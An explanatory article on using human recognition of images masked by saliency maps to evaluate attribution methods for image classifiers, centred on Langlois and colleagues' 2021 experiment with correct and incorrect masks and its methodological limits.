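# Using human recognition of masked images to test a model's saliency maps

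## What is a saliency map, and why show people only what it marks?

A saliency map gives each location in an image a score meant to show how much that location matters to a model's output. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that scores a photograph for every category it has learned. An attribution method computes the map from the model and the image. Researchers use saliency maps to find out why a classifier chose a label, and usually display them as heat maps over the photograph. Heat maps are difficult to judge by eye because a viewer who can see the whole photograph already knows what is in it. One remedy is to black out everything that scores low, briefly show people the rest, and compare how well they recognize the image with how well they recognize it under a mask from another image.

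The version of AlexNet, an early and fairly simple classifier, that was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, takes in 224 by 224 pixels and returns 1,000 scores. Suppose it is given a photograph of a boat on a lake, and the highest score goes to a kind of boat. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) described a simple way to trace that score back to the pixels. If the score were a weighted sum of pixel values, S(I) = w·I + b, the size of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but near a given photograph I₀ a linear function approximates it, with weights w = ∂S/∂I taken at I₀. These weights are the gradient of the class score, and a single backward pass through the network computes them all. Each pixel has three weights, for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues kept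 the largest in absolute size. The result is a 224 by 224 grid in which a high value marks a pixel where a tiny change would move the boat score a lot.

### From map to mask

A mask is a pattern, made from a saliency map, that hides part of an image. (A "backward mask" in vision science is different: it is a pattern flashed after a stimulus.) Most of the later discussion is about an experiment with correct and incorrect masks, which Langlois, Zhao and colleagues (2021) ran in *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity*. They call their maps "passive attention" because they computed them from already trained networks, rather than building a trainable attention module into the networks.

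They made each masked image in four steps. They turned the photograph grey, so that participants could not rely on colour. They blurred the map, because some methods produce speckled maps and others smooth ones. They set the lowest half of the map's values to zero. Then they multiplied the grey photograph by the map, pixel by pixel, which turned the pixels with zero values black. At AlexNet's resolution, about 25,000 of the 50,176 pixels would stay visible.

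The share of the image left visible is the revealed area. Holding it at 50% stops one map from beating another merely by uncovering more of the picture. It also discards information, because the threshold takes the top half of the locations whether the map spread its scores evenly or concentrated them all on the bow. Langlois and colleagues set the width of the blur to the value that best matched the maps to human data from earlier tasks, such as eye-tracking, so human data had already influenced the masks before any participant saw them.

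### Two families of attribution method

SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation refine the gradient calculation that Simonyan and colleagues described. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that raw gradients look noisy because the gradient can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person. Their method adds random noise to the photograph, computes a map, repeats this n times and averages the maps: M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise). Noise of 10% to 20% worked well, and using more than about 50 copies hardly changed the result. Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, alters the backward pass. Many networks contain units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient at a unit whose input was negative. Guided backpropagation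 also blocks it wherever the gradient arriving from the layer above is negative, which removes influences that would lower the score. The resulting maps are sharp, but Springenberg and colleagues note that the method computes an "imputed version" of the gradient rather than the true one, which later critics have strongly criticized. Langlois and colleagues combined the two methods by averaging guided backpropagation maps over 30 copies with 10% noise.

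Class activation mapping starts from the last convolutional layer, near the network's output. This layer holds a stack of activation maps, small grids that each respond to some visual pattern and preserve its rough position. The saliency map is a weighted sum of these grids, and the methods differ in how they find the weights. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of an activation map and averages it over the cells to get that map's weight. If Aₖ is the k-th activation map and αₖ is its averaged gradient, the saliency map is max(0, Σ αₖAₖ), where the zero discards locations that count against the class. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) does not use gradients. It masks the photograph with each activation map in turn, runs the masked photograph through the network, and uses the resulting class score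 to set that map's weight. This is a small version of the experiment with people, with the network classifying the masked photographs instead.

The two families produce very different maps for the same picture of a boat. A gradient map has a value for each pixel and can trace rigging or the edge of a hull. Grad-CAM's grid was 14 by 14 in the AlexNet and VGG networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels and the enlarged map is a soft blob. Neither fine detail nor smoothness is evidence that a map is accurate. Smilkov and colleagues say the speckle in a raw gradient map might be accurate if pixels scattered across the image really are central to the decision. Simonyan and colleagues warn that a map may capture only the most discriminative part of an object, perhaps just the boat's sail.

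### Faithfulness and recognisability

Faithfulness is how well a saliency map reflects what the model's output depends on, and assessing it need not involve people. Recognisability is how well people can name the content of an image from the part a mask reveals. One could measure it without a model, for example by using a mask that somebody drew by hand.

A region of an image is sufficient if it alone supports the decision, and necessary if the decision fails without it. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (2023), Müller, Thoß and colleagues describe testing sufficiency by showing only the marked area and checking whether classification still works, and testing necessity by hiding only that area and checking whether classification fails. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered portions of an image to find which ones a classifier's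 output depended on. Experimenters can run both tests on a network or a person, and the results may differ between the two.

A classifier trained on photographs that show boats only on water, and water only under boats, could score well by responding to the texture of ripples. If it does, a faithful map for the photograph of the boat on the lake marks the water. The water is sufficient for this classifier, because it still answers "boat" when only the water is visible, and necessary, because it stops doing so when only the hull is visible against black. People can recognise a boat from its hull, but ripples alone suggest a lake to them, unless the mask happens to leave a boat-shaped hole. The faithful map therefore produces a picture in which people cannot find a boat, while a map that marked the hull would produce a recognisable picture but misdescribe the classifier. A region can also be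 sufficient without being necessary. If the strip of water on the left and the strip on the right are each enough for the label, neither is necessary.

Selvaraju and colleagues report a similar real case. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 images of each from a search engine, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM maps marked faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training images, accuracy rose to 90%. The improvement is consistent with the network inferring gender from faces and hair, as the maps suggested, but the added images would also have helped if it had been inferring gender from clothing. A person who saw only the face would recognise it as a face at once but would have no good reason to name either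 profession.

The same paper argues that there is a trade-off between an explanation's faithfulness and how easily people can interpret it, because a completely faithful explanation would be the entire model, which nobody can understand. It therefore measured faithfulness separately, by covering patches of each image, recording how much the network's score changed, and comparing the result with the saliency map. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, both far below a perfect correlation of 1.

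### The argument behind the test

Why, then, should anyone expect people's recognition to bear on the quality of a map? The reasoning runs as follows.

1. The saliency map marks the parts of the image that the model uses.
2. The model uses the parts that people use.
3. So people who see only the marked parts should recognise the image, and should do worse when a mask from another image uncovers a similar amount of it.

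Step 2 is an assumption about the model, not the map. It is false in the case of the boat and the water, and a better attribution method would not make it true. So when participants fail to recognize an image, the result does not show whether the map was wrong or the model was unlike a person. Müller and colleagues list similar explanations for studies in which human and network maps differ: the network may use unsuitable areas, the attribution method may misidentify the areas the network used, or people may be mistaken about which areas matter most.

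Langlois and colleagues used the argument to learn about step 2. They wanted to know whether networks select the same visual information as people, which is one way to judge networks as models of human vision, and they relied on the attribution methods to show what the networks had selected. Anyone who wants to grade the maps has to assume instead that the network and people select similar information, because one set of recognition scores cannot support both conclusions.

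Two studies bear on this assumption, and both found that networks' maps differ from where people look. Lai, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks*, compared the attention maps of several networks with human eye movements and found a gap in all three tasks they tested. Networks whose maps were closer to human gaze were better at picking out the main object in a scene and at telling similar categories apart, but forcing the maps to match human gaze did little to improve recognition of actions in video. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps from a network that answers questions about pictures with maps of where people had looked. The correlation over 1,374 question-image pairs was 0.136, which is above chance but low. Neither study isolates step 2, because both rely on a map of the network's attention, and the mismatch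 may come from errors in that map.

"The parts that people use" is also ambiguous, because what people pick out as important may differ from what they rely on. Müller and colleagues review an experiment by Zhang and others (2019) in which participants ranked 50 segments of a scene by their relevance to its category. They put the segments of the main object first, while the network's map gave high relevance to the surroundings. New participants then saw the segments one after another, and they needed fewer of the network's choices than of the first group's to name the scene.

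### Earlier experiments with partly hidden images

Well before deep networks had saliency maps, vision scientists had a method for finding what people rely on, called "Bubbles", which Gosselin and Schyns introduced in 2001. *Linear and Non-Linear Visual Feature Learning in Rat and Humans* explains that such a method is needed because the visual system may detect a feature without using it to recognise an object. *Invariant visual object recognition and shape processing in rats* describes the original version, in which the experimenter covers a picture with an opaque black mask that has transparent round openings at random places, which change from trial to trial. The observer's answer depends on the locations that tend to be visible when the answer is correct and hidden when it is wrong. In *The dual nature of the human face*, 50 people in each of two tasks judged the trustworthiness or the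 dominance of computer-generated faces through openings like these. Bubbles uses many masks to build a map of what the observer relies on, whereas the test of saliency maps uses a map of what the network relies on to make a mask for the observer.

*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* describes an experiment by Ullman and others (2016) on how small a piece of a picture people can still recognise. The researchers cropped an image or lowered its resolution until more than half of the participants failed to name the object. The last version before that point is called a minimal recognisable image. Recognition drops steeply after it, and the "recognition gap" measures the drop. If 90% of people name the smallest recognisable crop and 20% name the largest unrecognisable one, the gap is 0.7. The gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for machine vision algorithms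 on the same crops. The researchers concluded that human vision uses features that the models of the time lacked.

That would count against step 2. However, the crops were chosen at the point where people's recognition fails, not where the machines' does, so a smaller gap for the machines is partly to be expected. Later researchers have searched for the point where the networks themselves fail. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, for example, looks for the smallest patches that a model still classifies correctly. The steep drop in human recognition also matters for masks, because when an image is near the limit of recognition, a slight shift in what the mask uncovers could leave most viewers unable to recognize it.

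The closest precursor to the masked-image test is an experiment in the Grad-CAM paper. Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs that contained exactly two labelled kinds of object, made a visualisation for each kind, and asked 43 online workers which of the two it depicted. They collected 810 answers per method, nine for each of 90 image-category pairs. With guided backpropagation alone, the workers were right in 44.44% of cases, below the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers multiplied the same visualisation by the Grad-CAM map, accuracy rose to 61.23%. Doing the same with deconvolution, an older related method, raised accuracy from 53.33% to 61.23%.

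These workers judged a visualisation produced by the attribution method, whereas a mask shows part of the photograph itself. Their task was also harder in one respect, because every photograph contained both objects and they needed a visualisation that separated the two classes to answer correctly. A masked photograph with a single subject doesn't require that separation.

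## How did the experiment with correct and incorrect masks work, and what did it find?

Langlois and colleagues used masks in the later stages of a longer study. They first took 25 photographs, used six methods to measure which parts of each one mattered to people, and ranked many kinds of network map by how closely they matched the human data. They then turned the best match and two weaker ones into masks and tested whether people could recognise the photographs through them. In a last experiment, they had networks classify photographs masked with human maps. The first stage determined both which network maps became masks and how much the researchers blurred them.

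### Six measures of what matters to people

The 25 photographs came from an earlier eye-tracking study, whose published data supplied three of the six measures. Langlois and colleagues collected the other three on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The last column of the table gives each measure's correlation with a "shared component" that they computed from all six.

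| Measure | What people did | Participants | Correlation with the shared component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch ratings | Rated how recognisable each of 144 small patches of a photograph was | 225 | 0.75 |
| Change sensitivity | Judged whether a red dot on the photograph had moved by 6 pixels | 1,575 | 0.74 |
| Spatial memory | Put a dot back where they remembered seeing it | 2,250 | 0.42 |
| Eye-tracking (three measures) | Looked freely, searched for a named object, or searched for whatever stood out | 22, 38 and 20 | 0.73 to 0.81 |

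The patch ratings come closest to asking people directly what they can recognise. Participants saw a circular patch, with a thumbnail of the whole photograph beside it for context, and rated the patch's content on a six-point scale. The two dot tasks are less direct because they measure how people register positions in different parts of a picture. In the memory version, 250 dots started at random places in each photograph, and the position each participant remembered became the next participant's dot. After 20 rounds, the accumulated errors showed which landmarks in the scene the remembered positions shifted towards.

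These measures agree only in part. The three eye-tracking maps correlated with one another at 0.72 to 0.86, but the memory maps correlated with them at 0.14 to 0.17, so even one photograph has no single map of what people use. Langlois and colleagues combined the measures using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much of their variation as possible. They gave the eye-tracking maps less weight so that three similar measures would not dominate. The resulting component accounted for 53.3% of the variance in the human data.

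### Which network maps came closest

The networks ranged from AlexNet to two designs that were recent in 2021, EfficientNet and the Vision Transformer. Langlois and colleagues computed maps for them with guided backpropagation and class activation mapping. They also took maps from networks with trainable attention modules, which learn to weight parts of an image during classification. They compared all maps at 100 by 100 pixels. For each kind of network map, they tried Gaussian blurs with a standard deviation of 0 to 30 pixels and kept the blur that gave the highest average correlation with the human maps.

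The maps that best matched the shared component came from one of the simplest networks, the ImageNet version of AlexNet, using guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad averaging. Their average correlation with the shared component was r = 0.71, so they account for about half of its variation (r² ≈ 0.5). The worst maps had a correlation of about zero.

Attribution method explained 35.9% of the variance in these correlations, network design 25.3%, and training set only 1.5%. An attribution method is supposed to reflect the network. If the choice of method affects the resemblance to people more than the network does, a low correlation is weak evidence that the network itself is unlike a person.

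Guided backpropagation methods averaged 0.51, trainable attention modules 0.38 and class activation methods 0.27. The modules were available for only some networks, so it is fairer to compare closely matched pairs. Guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad scored 0.64 on a VGG network, against 0.53 for a VGG network with an attention module. On two sizes of ResNet, another common design, it scored 0.68 and 0.63, against 0.31 and 0.32 for the versions with attention modules. In these pairs, the modules did worse than maps computed afterwards from ordinary networks, even though designers of attention modules have often wanted to imitate human attention.

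The best maps correlated more strongly with the shared component than with any single human measure, for which the highest correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.65. Langlois and colleagues take this as a sign that the maps capture something common to all six tasks. However, part of the increase comes simply from adding correlated measures together. Suppose two human measures correlate at 0.5 with each other, and a network map correlates at 0.5 with each of them. Its correlation with their sum is (0.5 + 0.5)/√(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5), or about 0.58. A map related to only one of the two would correlate less with the sum than with that measure, so the increase shows that the AlexNet map is related to several of the measures. It could occur without a further hidden quantity underlying all six tasks. Langlois and colleagues concede that summing also reduces noise, but they doubt that this explains the whole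 increase, because the separate measures were fairly reliable (correlations of 0.63 to 0.92 between halves of the participants).

Two saliency models that use no trained network predicted the human maps about as well as the best network maps did. This makes it harder to attribute the match between the network maps and the human maps to what AlexNet had learned.

### The recognition task, step by step

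Langlois and colleagues ran three recognition experiments, each with about 1,200 participants, to test whether the marked regions help people recognise images, which a correlation between maps can't show. One experiment used the AlexNet maps that had ranked first. The other two used Score-CAM and Grad-CAM maps, which had matched the human data less well. All the maps came from the same AlexNet, so only the attribution method differed.

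The last step in making a correct mask is to multiply the grey photograph by its blurred and thresholded map. If the map's values run from 0 to 1, a pixel where the map's value is 0.5 appears at half its original brightness. A map with a single steep peak will therefore show a bright spot surrounded by near darkness, even though half of the picture counts as revealed. This means two kinds of map can reveal the same area but differ in how much a viewer can make out.

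To make an incorrect mask, the researchers took a saliency map that the same method had produced for one of the other photographs and rotated it at random. They kept the result only if its correlation with the correct mask was below 0.4. The incorrect mask had the same style and revealed area as the correct one, but the positions of its openings were unrelated to the picture underneath.

The answer options came from a separate group of online workers. Five people described each photograph in three words or short phrases, and the one or two most frequent words became its caption.

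Each session then ran as follows.

1. The participant read that partly masked images would flash up briefly, and that a best guess was fine.
2. After four practice trials came ten real ones, each with a different photograph. Five had correct masks and five had incorrect masks, in mixed order.
3. Each masked photograph stayed on the screen for about 200 milliseconds.
4. The participant chose the caption that best described it from a list.

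In each session, a participant saw any given photograph at most once, under either the correct or the incorrect mask, so a clear view of a boat under the correct mask, for example, couldn't help them recognize it under the incorrect one. No set contained two photographs of the same category. Several of the 25 photographs showed cars or houses, and two street scenes with cars in the same set would have made the captions ambiguous.

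That protection covers only a single session. According to a footnote in *Appendix to "Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity"*, the researchers counted completed tasks and did not stop workers from doing several. The 3,600 recognition "participants" are therefore sessions, and some people may have seen the boat again under a different mask. Because they could have seen the masks in either order, repeat viewing would probably reduce the difference between the conditions rather than create one.

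Before the researchers excluded participants with very low accuracy, the 1,200 sessions for each kind of map added up to 12,000 trials, an average of 240 for each photograph under each kind of mask.

### People did better with the correct mask

Participants recognised the photographs better under correct masks than incorrect ones with all three kinds of map. The main score was d′, which measures how well people distinguish a photograph's caption from the wrong ones. Langlois and colleagues report p < 0.001 for guided backpropagation and Score-CAM. For Grad-CAM, they give p < 0.001 in the main text but p < 0.05 in the caption to their chart of d′ scores, and the weaker figure is safer to rely on.

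They also predicted that the benefit would be larger for maps that more closely resemble the human data. Such a difference between two differences is called an interaction. In a made-up example, people choose the right caption in 80% of trials with the correct mask and 50% with the incorrect mask for one method, but 65% and 50% for another. The benefits are 30 and 15 percentage points, and the interaction is the 15-point gap between them. As predicted, the d′ scores differed more between methods under correct masks than under incorrect ones (p < 0.001), and guided backpropagation gave higher d′ under correct masks than either class activation method did (p < 0.001).

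Langlois and colleagues show d′ and percentage accuracy as bars and do not state the averages in their text, so it is hard to say how large the benefit was in practice. The p-values give a rough lower bound on the differences between methods, which were compared with paired t-tests. If the pairs were the 25 photographs, as the analysis suggests, p < 0.001 requires t to be at least about 3.75. Dividing by √25 gives 0.75, so the average difference was at least about three quarters of the standard deviation of the differences across photographs. This makes the difference fairly consistent across these photographs, but it can't be converted into percentage points of accuracy.

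All three methods were applied to AlexNet, so guided backpropagation's advantage can't come from one network being more human-like than another. People found its maps more useful for recognising photographs, but that doesn't show that the maps describe AlexNet most accurately. Selvaraju and colleagues found the opposite order in their patch-covering test, where Grad-CAM did better than guided backpropagation. The comparison is loose, since the images differed and Langlois and colleagues added SmoothGrad averaging, but it is still a reason not to treat a ranking by human recognition as a ranking by faithfulness.

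### The reverse test, with networks as the viewers

Langlois and colleagues next masked the photographs with seven kinds of human map, one for each of the six measures and one for the shared component, and gave them to the networks. They kept the photographs in colour because the networks had learned from colour images, and greying them would have added another unfamiliar change. Each photograph appeared once with its own map and 24 times with the maps of the other photographs. Those 24 included any maps that resembled the correct one, which the researchers had excluded in the experiment with people. Some incorrect masks may have uncovered much of the right region, which would make the measured difference between correct and incorrect masks smaller.

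A network doesn't choose among a few captions. It ranks every category it knows, and many of the 25 scenes have no single right category. The researchers therefore took the network's top answer for the unmasked photograph as the standard, whether or not it was correct, and looked up the rank r of that answer for the masked photograph. With N categories in total, the score is

inverse-rank = N/(r + N).

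Suppose an ImageNet network, with N = 1,000, ranks a kind of boat first for the whole photograph and fifth once the mask is on. The score is 1,000/1,005, or about 0.995. It would have been 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999, if the boat had stayed first, and 0.5, the minimum, if it had dropped to last. The score barely changes when a right answer becomes a wrong one, and it responds mainly to large falls down the list. It also depends on the number of categories. Fifth place among the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, a collection of very small images that some of the networks had trained on, scores 100/105, or about 0.952, the same as 50th place among 1,000.

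The analysis used F statistics, which compare the variation between conditions with the variation left over. Noise alone would produce a value near 1.

| Comparison | F statistic | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Correct against incorrect masks | F(1,176) = 184.85 | Networks kept their original answer higher in the ranking under correct masks |
| Kind of human map | F(6,176) = 49.65 | Some kinds of map gave higher scores overall |
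| Interaction of the two | F(6,176) = 6.54 | The benefit of the correct mask depended on the kind of map |

All three results have p < 0.001. The second is the least informative because it includes the incorrect masks. Photographs masked with patch ratings scored higher than those masked with spatial memory maps even when the mask belonged to another picture. Langlois and colleagues suggest that some masks may have visual properties that suit the networks better. The interaction avoids this problem because it concerns the benefit of the correct mask over an incorrect one. That benefit tended to be larger for patch ratings, change sensitivity and the shared component, which had matched the network maps well, and smaller for eye-tracking maps.

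The effect also varied a good deal between photographs. Correct masks helped with most of them, but after adjusting for multiple comparisons, the researchers report significant effects only for the lighthouse, boat, house, dog and beach images.

### What Langlois and colleagues claimed

They concluded that the regions found by attention techniques in people and in networks are "mutually important for recognition". This claim is about shared visual selectivity. They did not present human recognition as a test of whether a saliency map is faithful.

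The experiments would be poorly suited to that purpose because neither had AlexNet classify photographs masked with its own maps, which would have directly tested whether the marked regions are sufficient for the network. The first experiment showed people photographs masked with AlexNet's maps, and the second gave networks photographs masked with human maps.

Langlois and colleagues describe the results as causal evidence, which is fair in the sense that recognition changed when they changed which parts of a photograph were visible. The results don't explain why AlexNet's maps marked those parts. In the preprint's headings for the two sections, they claimed that masks "boost" recognition, while in the conference version they used "influence". "Influence" is more accurate because participants never saw the photographs unmasked, and "better" always means better than with an incorrect mask.

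### How far the results carry

Langlois and colleagues say their main limitation is the small number of images. A detailed human map needed over a hundred participants per image, which made a larger set expensive. Thousands of sessions reduce the uncertainty about how people see these 25 images, but add no information about others. The researchers computed the error bars on the d′ chart by resampling the human responses, so the bars don't show how much the results would vary with different images.

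Each photograph also had only one correct mask for each kind of map. If the boat's mask happened to leave an unusually revealing outline, it helped every participant who saw the boat correctly masked. The incorrect masks came from different photographs at random rotations, so an unusually revealing one would have affected the results less.

The blur is a more awkward problem, because Langlois and colleagues call the recognition task a validation of the correlations but had already tuned the masks' blur to human data. They had also picked the leading map by its match to human data on the same 25 photographs, and one of the six measures was a rating of how recognisable each patch was. It is not very surprising that people could recognise the photographs using a map chosen partly for marking recognisable patches.

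The researchers checked whether the blur was overfitted. In 100 random splits, they chose it on 12 photographs and tested it on the other 13. For the best AlexNet map, the average correlation was 0.711 on the first group and 0.710 on the second. The blur therefore works on photographs not used to choose it, but it was still chosen to make the maps match human results. Tuning alone could not have given the correct masks their advantage. Correct and incorrect masks had the same blur, so if the maps had held no information about where things were in the photographs, the correct masks would have done no better. But tuning could have enlarged the advantage or changed the gap between methods. Researchers could measure this effect by choosing the method and blur on one set of photographs and then masking a second set.

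The recognition task used only masks from AlexNet, a network that was already old in 2021. The study included EfficientNet and the Vision Transformer in its correlations, but did not test whether people could recognise photographs masked with those models' maps.

### What later work says about newer networks

Later researchers have used the correlations more than the masking task. In the largest comparison, *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared raw gradient maps from 84 networks with human maps from online games in which players mark the parts of an object they think are important for recognising it. They expressed each correlation as a percentage of the agreement between people, which was 0.66. DenseNet121 did best at 38%, equivalent to a plain correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate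 than DenseNet121, the match with human maps declined as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network at 85.8%, reached only 22%, about the same as a network with 63% accuracy. The average of the human maps mostly marked the centre of the picture, yet it did at least as well as half of the networks.

The decline fits the earlier finding that a simple network gave the most human-like map, but the two studies' figures, 0.25 and 0.71, are not comparable. Fel and colleagues used raw gradients, a different correlation measure and different human data, and they avoided settings that would need tuning for each network. Because they used only one attribution method, part of the decline might reflect how raw gradients behave in newer networks. Langlois and colleagues had found that the method affected the match with human maps more than the network design did.

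In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), Linsley, Feng and Serre report a similar trend on three benchmarks, where networks' match to primate vision has levelled off or worsened as their accuracy has grown. Linsley and Serre also worked on the 2022 study, so this confirmation is not fully independent.

The trend may depend on how a network learns. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) cite work in which the built-in attention of vision transformers resembled human gaze after training without labels, but not when the same design was trained to classify labelled images. They also compared the attention of four image-captioning networks with the gaze of 49 people who described the same 200 pictures. The networks that best matched where people looked had diffuse attention that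 changed little between two tasks, and less than people's gaze did. Networks with more focused attention matched gaze less well and changed more with the task. A high correlation with human data can therefore come from a map that covers the right area broadly but isn't very specific, so correlations that depend on heavy blurring also call for caution.

Neither group repeated the comparison of correct and incorrect masks. Christian and colleagues showed people whole pictures. Fel and colleagues ran a rapid recognition task with masked images, but they made the masks from human maps, so their results don't show whether people could recognise a photograph masked with a recent network's saliency map.

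## What does the comparison with an incorrect mask rule out?

An incorrect mask controls for many ordinary reasons why people might recognise a partly hidden photograph. In each experiment by Langlois and colleagues, the correct and incorrect mask conditions used the same photographs, viewing time, network, attribution method and blur, and revealed roughly the same area. If people do better with the correct mask, the reason can't be that the photograph was easy, that its caption was a popular guess, or that seeing half of any picture is enough to recognise it.

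### Specific to the image or specific to the model

A map is specific to the image if it depends on what is in the photograph, and specific to the model if it depends on what the network has learned. The correct and incorrect masks came from different photographs but from the same network, so comparing them tests only whether the map is specific to the image. To test whether it is specific to the model, researchers would have to change the network, for example by giving it random weights.

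The two saliency models without a trained network matched the human maps about as well as the best network maps did. The *Appendix to "Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity"* explains that Graph-Based Visual Saliency measures contrast, brightness and the direction of edges across a picture, and marks places that differ from their surroundings. Boolean Map based Saliency marks regions that other regions surround, because people tend to see these as objects against a background. Both would probably mark the boat on the lake. People would then probably recognize the picture better through these maps than through masks from other photographs, although the maps contain no information about AlexNet. Langlois and colleagues didn't test this with people.

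The control for smoothness also works only within one attribution method. Because the blur differed between kinds of map, a guided backpropagation mask and a Grad-CAM mask can have openings of different sizes and shapes. If one method's openings were easier to see through, its incorrect masks should help people too, so it is useful to compare the two methods' benefits. But that comparison would miss any advantage from the openings' size or shape that appears only when they lie over the right part of the picture.

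### How much of the correct region does an incorrect mask show?

An incorrect mask usually shows some of the same region as the correct one. To calculate how much, treat every pixel of a mask as either open or closed. Let each mask be open at a share p of the pixels, and let both be open at a share q. The variance of each mask is then p(1 − p) and their covariance is q − p², so their correlation is

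r = (q − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

Solving for q gives p² + r·p(1 − p). Dividing by p gives the share of the correct region that is visible through the incorrect mask:

overlap = p + r(1 − p).

| Revealed area (p) | Overlap at r = 0 | Overlap at r = 0.4 | Lowest possible r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 70% | −1 |
| 20% | 20% | 52% | −0.25 |
| 5% | 5% | 43% | −0.05 |

Langlois and colleagues used a revealed area and correlation cutoff that allowed an incorrect mask to show almost 70% of the correct region. If each mask reveals a share p of the image and the two masks have correlation r, switching from the correct mask to the incorrect one hides (1 − p)(1 − r) of the correct region. With their revealed area, this is 30% at the cutoff and 50% when the masks are uncorrelated. If the masks were uncorrelated and each revealed 5% of the image, the switch would hide 95%.

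The threshold and the cutoff therefore affect the size of the benefit. Two teams could use the same maps and similar participants but report very different benefits because one revealed 5% of each photograph and the other 50%. The benefit need not rise in proportion to the area hidden, since people may recognise nothing at 5% and nearly everything at 50%, whichever mask they see. A clear benefit at 50% is stronger evidence for a map than its size suggests, because the incorrect masks left much of the correct region visible. For the same reason, finding no benefit at 50% would be weak evidence against a map.

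Overlap can also distort comparisons between attribution methods. Suppose one method's incorrect masks have an average correlation of 0.1 with the correct ones, and another's have 0.3. If each mask reveals 50% of the image, the incorrect masks share on average 55% and 65% of their revealed area with the correct ones, so the second method is tested against a stronger control. Grad-CAM's soft blobs might well overlap more than the finer maps from guided backpropagation. Researchers could check this by reporting the average overlap for each method.

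### Did the cutoff apply before or after thresholding?

The 70% ceiling holds only if Langlois and colleagues calculated the correlation after thresholding, when each part of a mask was either open or closed. They do not specify in the appendix whether they calculated it before or after this step. The README of the study's code repository, *neurips attention*, does not settle this either. It includes commands for computing the maps and points to the code for the experiment with networks, but lists no script for making the masks that people saw.

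If they correlated the full maps, the maximum overlap could be lower or higher than 70%. If the values of the two maps follow a joint normal distribution and each map is cut at its median, a correlation of 0.4 between the maps gives a correlation of (2/π) × arcsin(0.4), or about 0.26, between the open-or-closed masks, and an overlap of 63%. The overlap can be higher than 70% if the maps have a few steep peaks in different places. The correlation may then be low even though the rest of their top halves coincide almost completely, and the incorrect mask could show nearly all of the correct region.

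Rotation adds a smaller uncertainty. A square map turned by 45 degrees leaves about 17% of the original square uncovered, at the corners. If Langlois and colleagues thresholded first and left these corners black, some incorrect masks revealed less than half of the photograph, giving the correct masks an unfair advantage. Quarter turns would avoid the problem, but in the appendix they describe the rotation only as random and the thresholding as "roughly equalizing" the revealed area.

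### A cutoff with no lower limit

The cutoff excludes masks that are too similar to the correct one, but it allows masks that avoid the correct region. At a revealed area of 50%, a correlation of −0.4 gives an overlap of 30%, and a correlation of −1 gives none. A mask that covers the boat and reveals the sky and the near shore would easily pass. People might then do better with the correct mask partly because the incorrect one hid more of the boat than a randomly placed mask would have.

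This problem is worse because photographers often put their subject near the centre, so many correct masks probably open there. A mask from another photograph that opens in the middle still does so after rotation, so it's more likely to exceed the cutoff and be rejected. The remaining masks will tend to open nearer the edges. A correct mask could then do better just by showing the centre, where the subject of almost any photograph is likely to be. This weakens even the conclusion that the maps are specific to the image, although we can't tell how much without knowing where the accepted masks opened.

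A simple remedy would be to accept only correlations between −0.1 and 0.1, which keeps the overlap between 45% and 55% when half the image is revealed. Alternatively, researchers could include a wide range of overlaps. Langlois and colleagues planned 40 incorrectly masked versions of each photograph, enough to plot recognition against overlap. A steady rise in recognition as overlap increases would be better evidence that the marked region matters than a single difference between two conditions.

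### When the shape of the mask gives away the answer

Suppose the saliency map for the boat closely follows the edges of the hull and sail. The mask then has a boat-shaped hole, and a participant could choose "boat" even if the hole contained only grey.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in tests on networks. These tests remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how far the network's accuracy falls. Some versions also retrain the network on the altered pictures. In the paper's example, a network must determine whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so the test blacks it out. The retrained network can still answer correctly from the position of the black patch, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the good map gets a bad score.

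They describe the problem with mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the picture after the hidden pixels have been filled in. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side is the information about the class in the altered picture, which largely determines how accurate a network can be. On the right, I(x′; C | M) is the information the picture provides about the class when the mask is already known, and I(M; C) is the information in the mask's shape alone. The subtracted term is what the mask would add when the altered picture is already known. If every hidden pixel has one reserved colour, anyone can read the mask from the picture, so that term is zero and the total includes all of I(M; C). In the left-or-right example with equally common answers, the remaining background contributes 0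 bits and the shape contributes 1 bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy.

To test how much real masks reveal about a picture's category, Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, using only the open-or-closed masks. Its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full pictures. The masks that gave the highest accuracy came from Integrated Gradients, another gradient-based method, with SmoothGrad averaging.

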